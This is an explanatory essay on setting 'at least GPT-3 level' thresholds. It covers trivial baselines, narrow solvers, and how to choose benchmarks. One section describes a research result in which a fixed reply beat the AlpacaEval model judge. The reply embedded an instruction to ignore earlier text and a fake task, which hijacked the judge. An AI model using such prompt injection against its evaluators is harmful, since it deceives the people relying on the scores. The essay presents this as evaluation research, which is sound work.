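Perplexity is a worse choice for a criterion. Liu and colleagues did not compute it for the program alone, because the program gives many words a probability of zero, but they mixed its predictions with those of neural language models. The smallest GPT-2 model, GPT-3's predecessor with 117 million parameters, had a perplexity of 22.82 alone and 13.71 with the word counts. The largest GPT-2, with 1.6 billion parameters, had 14.42 alone. The lookup table therefore let the small model beat one about 14 times its size. It probably did not make the small model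 better at writing, since Liu and colleagues warn that the mixture may harm open-ended text by inserting completely irrelevant words. They also point out that perplexities are not comparable between models that divide text into different tokens, so a criterion that uses a published perplexity must also specify how the text is divided.

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) reported a higher figure that is easy to misread. Nguyen trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, on simple children's stories and compared its predictions with those of a large set of n-gram rules. Each rule took up to seven preceding tokens and could keep, ignore or generalise over any of them. The best rule's top prediction matched the transformer's 79% of the time on the stories and 68% of the time in a similar experiment on Wikipedia.

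However, no n-gram program achieved that 79%, because Nguyen chose the best rule separately for each prediction after seeing what the transformer had predicted. A single backoff model with seven tokens of context matched the transformer only 56.7% of the time, two points more than with five tokens. A prediction that matches the transformer's can also be wrong, since the transformer itself predicted the true next token 69.6% of the time. Nguyen thinks current language models go well beyond such rules, for instance when they write a rhyming poem about mathematics on request.

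N-gram models do worst when the answer depends on something much earlier in the text. In one of Brown and colleagues' sample prompts for LAMBADA, Alice is friends with Bob and goes to visit her friend, whose name the model has to supply. A 5-gram model uses only the last four words, "to visit her friend", which don't include "Bob". The program without a limit could use the whole passage only if its stored text already contained that passage.

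Counting words works best on artificial text. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) found that simple counting beat transformers on text generated by n-gram models. An author who used such text as a reference benchmark would rank a word counter above transformers, the type of model GPT-3 is.

### Why a criterion can't just say "no Markov chains"

An author who worries about these programs may want to write "Markov chains do not count". Read literally, that rule excludes GPT-3.

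*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proved that any model that writes one token at a time, with a finite vocabulary and a finite context window, is equivalent to a Markov chain. Each state is the entire text in the window, not just the last word. The paper's small example has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window that holds three, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible states. From 01, the model can only move to 010 or 011. Once the window is full, the oldest token drops out, so 011 leads to 110 or 111. The probability of each move is the probability the model assigns to the next token.

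GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 2,048 tokens, so there are 50,257<sup>2,048</sup>, or about 10<sup>9628</sup>, possible full windows. A 5-gram model with the same vocabulary has about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible contexts of four tokens. GPT-3 was trained on only 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> tokens, so almost every long text it processes is new to it. A model based on word counts has no entry for a new context and must fall back on a shorter one, while GPT-3 computes probabilities from the whole window. Authors usually care about this difference, which the term "Markov chain" doesn't capture.

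Many current systems keep notes or files outside the context window, but such a system is still a Markov chain if its state includes those notes and files and its memory is finite. The rule would then exclude practically every computer program, and anyone who had bet against a "yes" could use it to dispute the result.

A threshold could instead set a minimum context length, for example by requiring that the candidate's answers depend on text more than 100 tokens back. An evaluator can test this without access to the system's internals by changing an early word. This rule excludes a 5-gram model, but a program could satisfy it by copying the first word of the prompt into every reply, and the program in *Infini-gram* has no fixed context limit. Banning stored word counts would exclude the *Infini-gram* program, but evaluators can't inspect closed systems for such counts, and the ban would also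 exclude a capable neural model that uses them as an extra component.

It seems better to exclude programs by what they can't do. An author can write pairs of prompts that end in the same words but have different right answers. One prompt might say that Ana keeps her key in the drawer and her ring in the box, and the other might swap them. Both continue with the same 30 words and end with "To get her key, Ana opened the". A program that reads only the last 20 words gets the same input both times. If it always gives its most probable word, it can't get both right. If it picks at random, it gets both right at most a quarter of the time.

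Most programs with unlimited n should also fail on new sentences, because long matches will be rare. Even on ordinary text, the longest match that Liu and colleagues' program found was six tokens or fewer about half the time. Nobody can run GPT-3 on new pairs, so the pairs can only serve as an entry condition for candidates, with a pass mark well above 25%. Comparing candidates with GPT-3 itself requires published tests that depend on distant text, such as LAMBADA.

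### Answering without the question

Models can score above chance on multiple-choice tests without seeing the questions, and chance correction doesn't account for this. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) removed the questions from ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU and HellaSwag, and gave models only the four answer options. They tested four open-weight models with 2.7 billion to 70 billion parameters, using prompts that included worked examples in the same format. The models did significantly better than the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. The highest score was 58.5%, by LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag, 33 points above that baseline.

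One possible explanation was that the models had memorised the test answers. To check, Balepur and colleagues showed them each question with blank options, no options or four copies of the right answer, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. The models rarely beat the baseline. On HellaSwag, the style of the options probably helped the models, because people wrote the right endings and a model wrote the wrong ones.

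Some of the success may reflect real reasoning, because LLaMA-2 could sometimes work out the missing question from the options. Balepur and colleagues looked at 43 science questions where it had invented an answerable question and then chosen the right option. In 42% of these cases, the invented question had the same meaning as the original. A high score without the question is therefore a warning about the test, but it doesn't prove that a simple program could pass.

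*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives stronger evidence of that kind. Models trained on the answer options alone, without the beginning of the story, reached 87% on HellaSwag, almost eight points more than GPT-3. They reached 93% on GoldenSwag, a version of HellaSwag on which prompted models do worse without the question. More options don't solve the problem either. On MMMU-Pro, which asks about images and has ten options per question, the models scored 51% without the image or the question, compared with 10% for guessing.

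Harder questions may not do much to keep out guessing. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that newer models scored far better on ARC and MMLU when they saw the question than when they saw only the answer choices. But on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, GPT-5 Mini and two other models scored about the same with or without the question when they answered without step-by-step reasoning.

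The way a test presents its options also affects the comparison with GPT-3. On most multiple-choice tests, Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the question and compared the probabilities it assigned to each possible answer. GPT-3 was not shown the options side by side, so it could not pick out the odd one. A modern candidate is usually given them all at once. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), a comparison of 27 models on 15 benchmarks, found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to other performance if the models reasoned only before they were shown the options. An author can make this restriction on reasoning a test condition for candidates.

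Deleting every question that a model can answer from the options alone may remove many that are simply easy. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed questions, gives only the options to three strong models and takes the majority result, because single models produce noisy results. Questions that models could answer this way had much higher scores in normal testing, but the smaller group that the toolkit classed as having shortcuts had slightly lower scores.

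### A constant reply that beat GPT-4

Tests with open-ended answers often use another language model as the judge. In AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge compares a candidate's reply to each of 805 instructions with a reply from a version of GPT-4, and the candidate's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, entered programs that ignored the instruction and always gave the same reply.

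Ordinary constant replies that requested a high rating or claimed to meet all the criteria won less than 1% of the comparisons. Zheng and colleagues then wrote a reply that imitated the layout of the judge's own instructions. It included an instruction to ignore the earlier text and a fake task, "Output nothing", with two empty answers. The judge treated the fake task as the real one and, because the two answers were equally good, tended to choose the first. The reply also worked when the evaluators swapped the order of the replies being compared.

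| Constant reply or model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fake task | 76.8% | 59.5% |
| Fake task with optimised opening | 86.5% | 76.9% |
| Best verified model, before October 2024 | 57.5% | 51.3% |

The length-controlled rate corrects for judges' preference for long replies, and this correction helped the short reply. For the optimised version, Zheng and colleagues used an automatic search to find an opening string that made the judge more likely to choose the reply. They ran the search on a separate public set of instructions, so the method would have worked even if the test questions had been secret.

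AlpacaEval would have passed a baseline check that used an ordinary constant reply, because that reply lost almost every time. Such a check can catch a scoring rule that accidentally rewards empty answers, but not someone who cheats deliberately. An evaluator who reads even five of the candidate's replies would notice that they are identical. Zheng and colleagues studied only model judges, so their result is little evidence about tests that compare each reply with a known answer.

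### The agent that did nothing

Tests of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools, create another way to pass with no ability. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents, with a language model playing the customer. The agent can look up and change records, and must follow company rules. At the end, the scoring code compares the database with the state it should be in.

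Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer may ask to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The database should then stay unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. A threshold of "at least GPT-4o level on the airline tasks" would therefore have admitted a program that could not look up a ticket.

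Later work found the same fault on a smaller scale in the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a check using only old transcripts and the scoring code, without running an AI model. The code properly gave full marks to a correct transcript and none to a copy with one wrong database entry, but it also passed an empty transcript on 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or about 4%. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) treats credit for an empty result as a measurement failure even if the agent did nothing to exploit the test.

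The fault is easy to fix if the scoring rule also requires the agent to tell the customer that the change isn't possible. Deleting the impossible tasks would be worse, because knowing when to refuse is part of the job.

### Running the baselines

Before choosing a reference benchmark, the threshold's author should run simple programs on it and compare their scores with the reference system's. Most of these programs take a few lines of code. The n-gram models take more code, but Liu and colleagues host a public service for querying theirs.

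| Baseline | Where to run it | What a high score reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Tests with fixed options | The reference system may be at chance |
| Most common answer | Tests with fixed options | The answer key is uneven |
| 5-gram model and n-gram model without a limit | Word prediction and text completion | The test needs little context |
| Options without the question | Multiple-choice tests | The options give away the answer |
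| One fixed reply | Open questions and model judges | The scoring rule accepts irrelevant text |
| List of all possible answers | Tests that search the reply for the right answer | The scoring rule doesn't penalise wrong answers |
| Empty reply or no action | Every test | Some tasks need no work |

The reply that lists every possible answer comes from a checklist by Zhu and colleagues, who warn that some scoring code only checks whether the right answer appears somewhere in the reply. None of these programs searches through possible solutions or has memorised the test, so the threshold's author needs other safeguards against programs that do either.

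The criterion should include a minimum lead for the reference system over the best baseline, because chance alone can produce a small lead. If a system guesses on n questions with probability c of being right, the standard deviation of its score is √(c(1 − c)/n). For the third part of ANLI, with 1,500 questions and three choices, this gives 1.2 percentage points, the same as Brown and colleagues' estimate. A lead of three standard deviations over guessing is a sensible minimum. On a two-choice test, that is about 4 points with 1,500 questions and 15 points with 100. On very large tests even a trivial lead can pass this check, so the criterion should also include a minimum lead size that doesn't depend on the number of questions, such as a corrected score of 0.2.

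If the reference system fails either check, as GPT-3 does on WiC, the author should drop the benchmark. If it passes but a baseline scores well above guessing, the author can keep the benchmark and replace c in the formula with the baseline's score. With LLaMA-2's 58.5% as the baseline, GPT-3's corrected score on HellaSwag falls from 0.72 to 0.50. Removing individual questions is more precise, but it requires the reference system's answer to each question, and often only the total score is available.

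HellaSwag also shows that the choice of baseline can determine whether a test is usable. Trained models reached 87% from the options alone, and against that baseline GPT-3's 79.3% becomes a negative score, so the test would have to be dropped. The lower baseline is fair if candidates may not train on HellaSwag's own training questions, since GPT-3 was given only a few worked examples. But evaluators usually can't verify what a closed system was trained on, so it is safer to leave HellaSwag out unless the criterion is limited to candidates with public training data.

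## Keeping out tree search and other narrow programs

### A pocket calculator against GPT-3

One test in the GPT-3 paper is adding two five-digit numbers. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that GPT-3 got 9.3% of these sums right with worked examples and 0.65% without them. A pocket calculator that could read the questions would get them all right. On two-digit sums it would tie with GPT-3, which got 100% in Brown and colleagues' tests.

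Random guesses, fixed replies and Markov chains do badly at five-digit addition, so running them as baselines would not show an author that a calculator passes the test. The calculator passes because it can add, not because it exploits a fault in the test. It is a narrow program, meaning one that can attempt only a single kind of task.

A stronger reference system such as GPT-5 doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary arithmetic software would still beat it at adding long numbers. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 98.4% of a set of long additions right with full reasoning and 76.6% with minimal reasoning.

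### How tree search works

A calculator computes its answer directly, but many other narrow programs use tree search, which tries sequences of moves until one reaches the goal.

Suppose there is a 3-litre jug, a 5-litre jug and a tap, and the goal is to have exactly four litres in the large jug. The six possible moves are to fill either jug, empty either jug, or pour one into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. The position (3, 2) means three litres in the small jug and two in the large one.

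1. The program starts at (0, 0) and tries all six moves. Only two change anything, and they lead to (3, 0) and (0, 5).
2. It tries all six moves from each of those positions and finds three new ones: (3, 5), (0, 3) and (3, 2).
3. It continues in the same way, ignores positions it has already seen, and stops when the large jug holds four litres.

The program succeeds on the sixth move, with the sequence (0, 5), (3, 2), (0, 2), (2, 0), (2, 5), (3, 4). There are 6 + 6<sup>2</sup> + … + 6<sup>6</sup> = 55,986 sequences of up to six moves, but they lead to only 14 different positions, counting the start. So a program that records the positions it has reached has very few to examine.

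The program works without any knowledge of water because its author supplied the list of moves, their effects and a way to recognise success. For many real problems, supplying these is the hard part.

The computation needed for search grows quickly with the number of options per move. With b options per move, there are b<sup>d</sup> sequences of d moves. Four arrow keys give 4,096 sequences of six moves. If a player can click on any cell of a 64 × 64 grid, there are 4,096 options for the first move and almost 17 million sequences of two moves. Good search programs therefore rank the options and try the promising ones first.

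### Olympiad geometry on a laptop

AlphaGeometry, an AI system from January 2024, solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. The system combined a language model trained on 100 million machine-made proofs with a program that deduces new facts from geometric rules.

*Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) tested much older techniques on the same 30 problems. Wu's method, from the 1970s, turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations and checks by algebra whether the conclusion follows. It uses no tree search or language model. The researchers also ran it alongside rule-based deduction, a kind of search that keeps applying fixed rules until no new facts appear, and counted a problem as solved if either program solved it.

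| System or group | Problems solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Wu's method | 15 |
| Average contestant | 15.2 |
| Average bronze medallist | 19.3 |
| Wu's method and rule-based deduction | 21 |
| Average silver medallist | 22.9 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 |
| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | 27 |

The classical pair solved only four fewer problems than AlphaGeometry, using a laptop without a graphics processor and at most five minutes per problem. Wu's method solved 15 problems, 14 of them within five seconds each. Neither program can read a sentence, but together they would meet a threshold of "at least bronze-medallist level" on this test.

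Sinha and colleagues had to translate the problems by hand into a format that the software for Wu's method accepts, and four of the 30 could not be expressed in it. The selection of problems also affected AlphaGeometry's score. AlphaGeometry solved 83% of these 30, but *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that it solved 54% of all IMO geometry problems since 2000 and that its successor solved 84%.

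Candidates no longer need the problems translated for them. At the 2025 IMO, Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level while working entirely in ordinary language, as *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) recounts. A criterion can now require candidates to work from the problems exactly as contestants see them, which excludes Wu's method unless it is paired with a program that translates them.

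### Brute force on ARC-AGI-1

François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Each task typically shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

Brute-force program search treats this like the jug puzzle. A programmer writes a library of small operations, such as rotating or cropping a grid. The program tries combinations of them until one gives the right output for every example, then applies that combination to the new grid. A library of 100 operations gives 10,000 two-step programs and 100 million four-step programs.

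Brute-force program search won the first ARC-AGI competition, in 2020, with about 20% of the private tasks. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report that 49% of those tasks were solved by at least one entry, and that most of the successful entries used some form of brute-force search. A single program combining the entries would also have to choose between their different answers, so 49% is an upper limit on its score. Even so, a method that does little abstract reasoning could solve about half of a test of abstract reasoning. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) found that, as late as December 2024, program search guided by neural networks did not decisively beat brute-force search.

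ARC Prize explicitly aimed to make ARC-AGI-2 "less brute-forcible". The new tasks combine several rules. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a frame, rescale the coloured objects and fit them into holes of the same shape. Every additional step multiplies the number of programs a search has to try. ARC Prize also compared tasks and removed overlaps where a single program would probably solve both. People could still do the tasks, since at least two volunteers solved each one.

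| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Icecuber, brute-force winner of 2020 | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.7 (8K) | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| o3 (Medium) | 53.0% | 3.0% |

The brute-force program and the language models both lost nearly all of their score on the new test. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise, so in May 2025 the test could not distinguish the two kinds of system. Scores soon rose, and a team from Nvidia won that year's competition with 24%.

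Making a test harder keeps out search programs, but a weak reference system such as GPT-3 may then score zero, and every candidate would count as "at least GPT-3 level". Even in March 2026, models that answer without step-by-step reasoning did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, so GPT-3, which is far weaker, is unlikely to have a useful score on either version.

### Graph search on the preview games

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with games. In 2025, ARC Prize released a preview with three public games and three private ones. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program for the preview that uses no language model and no training.

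The program divides each screen into single-coloured shapes and ranks them by how much they look like buttons. It keeps a map of every screen it has seen and what each action did there. If the current screen has promising actions it hasn't tried, it picks one at random. Otherwise it takes the shortest known route to a screen that has some. It tries less promising actions only when the more promising ones run out.

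With 4,000 actions per game, the search program solved a median of 10 levels of the private games over five runs, and random play solved a median of six, also over five runs. An agent that used GPT-4.1 to write code solved five in a single official run, so the gap between it and random play means little. In eight-hour runs, the search program solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels across all six games. It did worst where the number of possible positions was very large.

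In the official competition, a bug limited the program to 12 levels. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) lists the program with the other entries and gives their scores for using few actions.

| Entry | Levels solved | Actions | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose, a small network that learns which actions change the screen | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel, a search with a learned ranking | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
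| Rudakov and colleagues' graph search | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian, the GPT-4.1 agent | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |

Graph search solved more than twice as many levels as the language model, but it used 23 times as many actions and got less than half the efficiency score. Search therefore does better under a criterion that counts solved levels, while one that rewards using fewer actions favours systems that work out the rules.

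### How ARC Prize screened the final games

ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games were "too friendly to random search". For the full benchmark, which came out in March 2026, its designers tested every game automatically before accepting it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the checks:

- Random play for up to 50,000 steps should not beat any level by accident.
- Random play for 1,000,000 steps should not beat any level after the first, which serves as a tutorial.
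- A program maps the positions that a player can reach in a level and estimates how often random play would win. The limit is 1 win in 10,000 tries.

The designers allow some lucky wins in tutorial levels. In the first level of the game ls20, random play wins once in 355 tries, a rate about 28 times the limit.

These checks measure how often random play succeeds, but a systematic search doesn't rely on chance. If the jug puzzle ended after six moves, random play would solve it once in 46,656 tries, well within ARC Prize's limit, while a search solves it by looking at 14 positions.

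The scoring rule does more to discourage search. It divides the number of actions people take by the number the system takes and squares the result, so a system that takes 100 actions where people take 10 gets 1% for that level. ARC Prize also stops a system once it has used five times as many actions as people do, at which point it could earn at most 4% for the level. The tutorial counts for only a fifteenth of the score in a five-level game.

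However, only actions in the game count, and a system can do any amount of computation between them. The agent in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) writes a program that imitates the game, plans inside this copy and acts in the real game only to carry out the plans it selects. With GPT-5.5, it fully solved 15 of the 25 public games. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 99.9 on the same games with a similar method and 40.7 when it could not run code.

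It seems right to give credit for this kind of planning, because these agents have to discover the rules and the goal before they can plan, whereas a person gave the jug program its rules.

The public games are weaker evidence than the private ones, though. ARC Prize made them easier on purpose and showed that a program can score 100% on them by replaying human moves. *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) claims that trivial strategies, such as repeating one action, can beat all 25, with some help from a bug in the game software. The paper is a single-author preprint, and nobody seems to have confirmed the claim. It also reports that an entry based on plain search scored 30% on the competition's public leaderboard. According to ARC Prize (2026), language-model agents held the top three places in the competition by the end of June, although the second-placed entry also had a built-in rule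 that favoured clicks on small, button-like shapes.

### Banning the method

A definition that excludes all programs using tree search would rule out chess engines, but also some of the most capable systems. MuZero learned a model of each game it played and searched through that model, and it reached superhuman level at board games and Atari video games without being given the rules.

The ban might also exclude language models, since a developer can have one write many solutions and keep the best. *MADIL* (2025) argues that generating answers on a massive scale can count as brute-force search. *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!* (2025) recounts a similar comparison by Chollet for OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models. If two forecasters disagreed about whether a closed model searches, they couldn't inspect the model to check.

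The ban also misses its target, because the calculator and Wu's method don't use tree search.

Definitions by method tend to grow long. *Will Transformer-Based LLMs Make Up ≥75% of Parameters* is a Manifold market about what share of the best AI system in 2029 will be a language model. A copy from October 2025 has eight rules for edge cases, such as systems that combine several models. The market excludes planning programs that have no trained parameters, so a language model with a powerful chess engine attached would count as entirely a language model.

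### Capping the cost

Another option is to let candidates search but limit what they can spend on computing. Manifold Markets' *When will AIs be good at solving complex problems?* compares AI systems with people on Codeforces, a programming contest site. In a copy from July 2025, it limits a system to $80 of computing resources per contest. The limit is meant to exclude massive, inefficient computation that "may as well be equivalent to a large team of humans".

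A cost cap suits questions about affordable systems, but it does little to keep out narrow programs, which are often cheap to run. Wu's method took seconds on a laptop. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 cost an estimated $200 per task to score 76% on ARC-AGI-1 and $20,000 per task to score 88%. An $80 limit per task would have excluded both o3 runs and admitted the brute-force program that won in 2020.

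A dollar cap also allows more computation every year as computing gets cheaper. It usually covers only the test itself, so a developer can run a long search beforehand and store the results. If the concern is blind trial and error, the author should instead limit the number of attempts or actions, as ARC Prize does.

### Requiring breadth

A breadth rule keeps out narrow programs because they can't do other tasks. It requires one unmodified system to take many different kinds of tests, with no code written for any particular test. A calculator, for example, would fail the trivia questions.

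The ban on task-specific code is essential because a high score on one game may reflect a strategy that people built into the software and that happens to suit that game. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses using only three of its public games, then tried the harnesses on the others. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

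A developer can still bundle ten narrow programs behind a router, a small program that recognises each test and passes its questions to the right program. Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* tries to prevent this by requiring a "unified" system. For example, the system should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe its progress during a video game, to show that it isn't just a set of separate programs.

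This is better than a rule about the system's internal structure, because an evaluator can test it from outside. A ban on internal routers, for example, would accidentally exclude the many language models that use them to send each piece of text to different parts of the network. An author can also add a few questions that need two skills at once. One might describe a shop that has 48,317 stamps and buys 25,906 more, and ask for a polite letter to the seller that states the new total. Neither the calculator nor a 5-gram model could answer this alone, because the calculator can't write the letter and the 5-gram model can't add.

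A bundle whose router is a good language model would pass, since that model could write the letter and call the calculator for the sum. But such a bundle is really a language model that uses tools. The table compares the three rules for a criterion whose tests include chess.

| Rule | Chess engine | Language model that calls a solver | Narrow programs behind a router |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tree search | Excluded | Excluded if the solver searches | Excluded if any part searches |
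| Cost cap | Admitted | Usually admitted | Admitted |
| Breadth, with tests known in advance | Excluded | Admitted | Admitted |
| Breadth, with some new mixed tasks | Excluded | Admitted | Probably excluded |

Requiring breadth, with some new tasks, works best for "at least GPT-3 level". Whether the language model in the middle column should pass depends on the tool it uses. It should pass with a general tool, such as a code interpreter, that is available on every test, because the model still has to recognise the problem and translate it, which people had to do for Wu's method. The rule should exclude a solver that the developer added for one test, because that is task-specific code. A strict comparison with GPT-3 allows no tools.

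### When a narrow solver should count

Someone who needs a geometry proof may not care whether a language model or an algebra program produced it. Sinha and colleagues argue against dismissing Wu's method just because people can't easily read its proofs. They consider similarity to human reasoning and generality to be separate qualities, each with its own merits.

Narrow programs should count whenever a criterion's purpose concerns a result, as in a forecast of when computers will solve olympiad geometry problems. Safety rules also concern results, and requiring breadth in them could do harm. A program that makes it ten times cheaper to find new software vulnerabilities helps attackers equally whether or not it can do anything else. If a safety rule exempted that program for being narrow, it would leave out a danger it was meant to cover.

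Such a criterion should name the task and not mention GPT-3. "At least GPT-3 level" suggests a system that people can give many kinds of work, which a collection of specialized programs can't easily replace. *Does generality pay*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that using several separate systems for one job adds coordination overhead that a more unified system might avoid. A forecaster who wants to know whether small companies can afford a general assistant should therefore require breadth, even if a cheaper specialized program exists for every test on the list.

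## Choosing the reference benchmarks

### Every test in the paper

The Manifold market *Will it cost less than 100k USD to train and run*, which is about a model that beats GPT-3, required every benchmark in the GPT-3 paper. Its creator wanted to avoid arguments about which benchmarks count, but later called the requirement "a poor choice" in a comment on the market.

The author had a candidate in mind, Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta. Its training took 184,320 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, or about $92,000 at the author's estimate of $0.50 an hour. The author didn't know whether anyone had run it on all the tests, and offered to try. After checking as many as possible, the author reported that Llama 2 "consistently very slightly" beat GPT-3 and asked whether anyone objected to a "yes". In a copy from 4 April 2025, three months after the deadline, the market was still unresolved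 at 85%.

One trader put 95% on someone training a model "reasonably better than GPT-3" for under $100,000, but only 85% on the market resolving yes. The gap came partly from doubts about whether anyone could establish the cost and partly from doubts about whether they could show that the model was better.

The same trader's best evidence came from MMLU, a test that was not on the list and came out after the GPT-3 paper. Flan-T5-XXL, a small Google model, scored 55% on it, against GPT-3's 44%. Other traders cited a model of "GPT-3 quality" from MosaicML for about $450,000. A post on Databricks' site makes a similar claim, but bases it on a scaling law (a formula that predicts performance from a model's size and the amount of training text) rather than on test results.

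### What a reference benchmark needs

A shorter list of benchmarks is easier to run, but someone has to decide which ones to include. GPT-3's score on each should be well above the baselines and well below the ceiling. WiC is too hard, because GPT-3 does no better than chance on it. Two-digit addition is too easy, because GPT-3 scored 100%. No candidate can beat that, and a candidate that gets even one sum wrong scores lower than GPT-3.

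Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put this into a formula for how well a question separates AI systems:

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best current systems, and z is how predictable the question has become to developers or models, from 0 to 1. The function φ is highest at zero, so a question separates systems best when its difficulty matches their ability. For example, in the Rasch model, a simple statistical model of tests, the information a question provides about a system is p(1 − p), where p is the system's chance of answering correctly. That is 0.21 for a question the system gets right 70% of the time, and about 0.02 for one it gets right 98% of the time.

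Esposito and Zhang want to compare the best systems, so their c rises every year and old questions lose their value. For a threshold at GPT-3 level, c should be GPT-3's ability, which no longer changes, so only z gets worse with time. TriviaQA is therefore still useful here, even if the best systems of 2026 answer nearly every question.

The task should also test the capability the author has in mind. GLUE is a widely used set of eight language tests that its designers presented as a measure of general language understanding. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) points out that seven of the eight involve matching two or more pieces of text. This format favours transformers, whose design makes such comparisons easy, and it is unclear how much the format has to do with understanding language. An author who wants to know whether a candidate can write a letter or follow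 an instruction would learn little from GLUE.

The questions have to be sound, so that correct answers are marked correct. Even a low error rate matters when two systems have similar scores, which is when people argue over whether one is "at least" as capable as the other. Dehghani and colleagues cite research that found wrong labels on 6% of the validation images in ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Correcting the labels in this and other popular tests changed the ranking of models, especially those with similar scores.

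Somebody must still be able to run the test when the question resolves. Anyone can save a copy of a public test such as LAMBADA, but most people depend on Epoch AI for scores on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, only 12 of its 338 problems are public. Keeping the rest private helps prevent contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data.

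The benchmarks together should also cover what made the reference system notable. Five excellent trivia tests, for example, would mostly measure how many facts a model remembers.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

GPT-3 was notable for learning new tasks from examples in the prompt, and no standard benchmark seems to isolate that ability. A few-shot score also reflects what the model already knew. On TriviaQA, for instance, GPT-3 achieved most of its few-shot score with no examples in the prompt. The improvement from adding examples measures the ability more closely.

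| Test | GPT-3 without examples | GPT-3 with several examples | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 81.5 | 85.0 | 3.5 |
| TriviaQA | 64.3% | 71.2% | 6.9 |
| Five-digit addition | 0.65% | 9.3% | 8.65 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4% | 41.5% | 27.1 |

Some of the gains from adding examples to the prompt may come from learning how to format an answer. A model that replies with a full sentence may be marked wrong until the examples show that answers should be only names. Requiring the same gain from a candidate could also exclude a model that is better than GPT-3. A modern chat model that does well with only an instruction has less room to improve, so it could fail a 27-point requirement on WebQuestions.

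ARC-AGI-1 tests something similar, but it is probably too hard for GPT-3.

An author could instead write a small test with made-up rules. One prompt might give the examples "blue dax → blue blue" and "red dax → red red", and end with "green dax →". Another might give "blue dax → dark blue" and "red dax → dark red", with the same ending. A system that ignores the examples can't reliably answer both correctly. Like the paired prompts about Ana's key, these questions can only serve as an entry condition. The comparison itself should use GPT-3's few-shot scores from several kinds of task.

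### How much the choice of tasks matters

Two careful authors could follow all this advice and still choose different benchmarks. To measure how much that choice can affect rankings, Dehghani and colleagues ranked about 55 language models by their average score on every possible subset of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a successor to GLUE. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different versions of the top three.

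Dehghani and colleagues found the same instability when they ranked 32 models on VTAB, a set of 19 image tasks. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The average correlation between a single task's ranking and the overall ranking was about 0.60, so the two rankings typically put roughly 80% of pairs in the same order. Some tasks had a negative correlation, which means their rankings put more pairs in the opposite order than in the same order. On Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that handle long inputs, the overall winner did not come first on any of the five tasks for which the researchers list results.

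*Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) still treats the choice of datasets as an open problem and warns that modest changes in the tasks can change the winner. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on an index that combines many benchmarks. On the software engineering version of the index, Fable led by 167 to 164. So Fable would fail the criterion "at least Astra level" on the general index but pass it on the software one.

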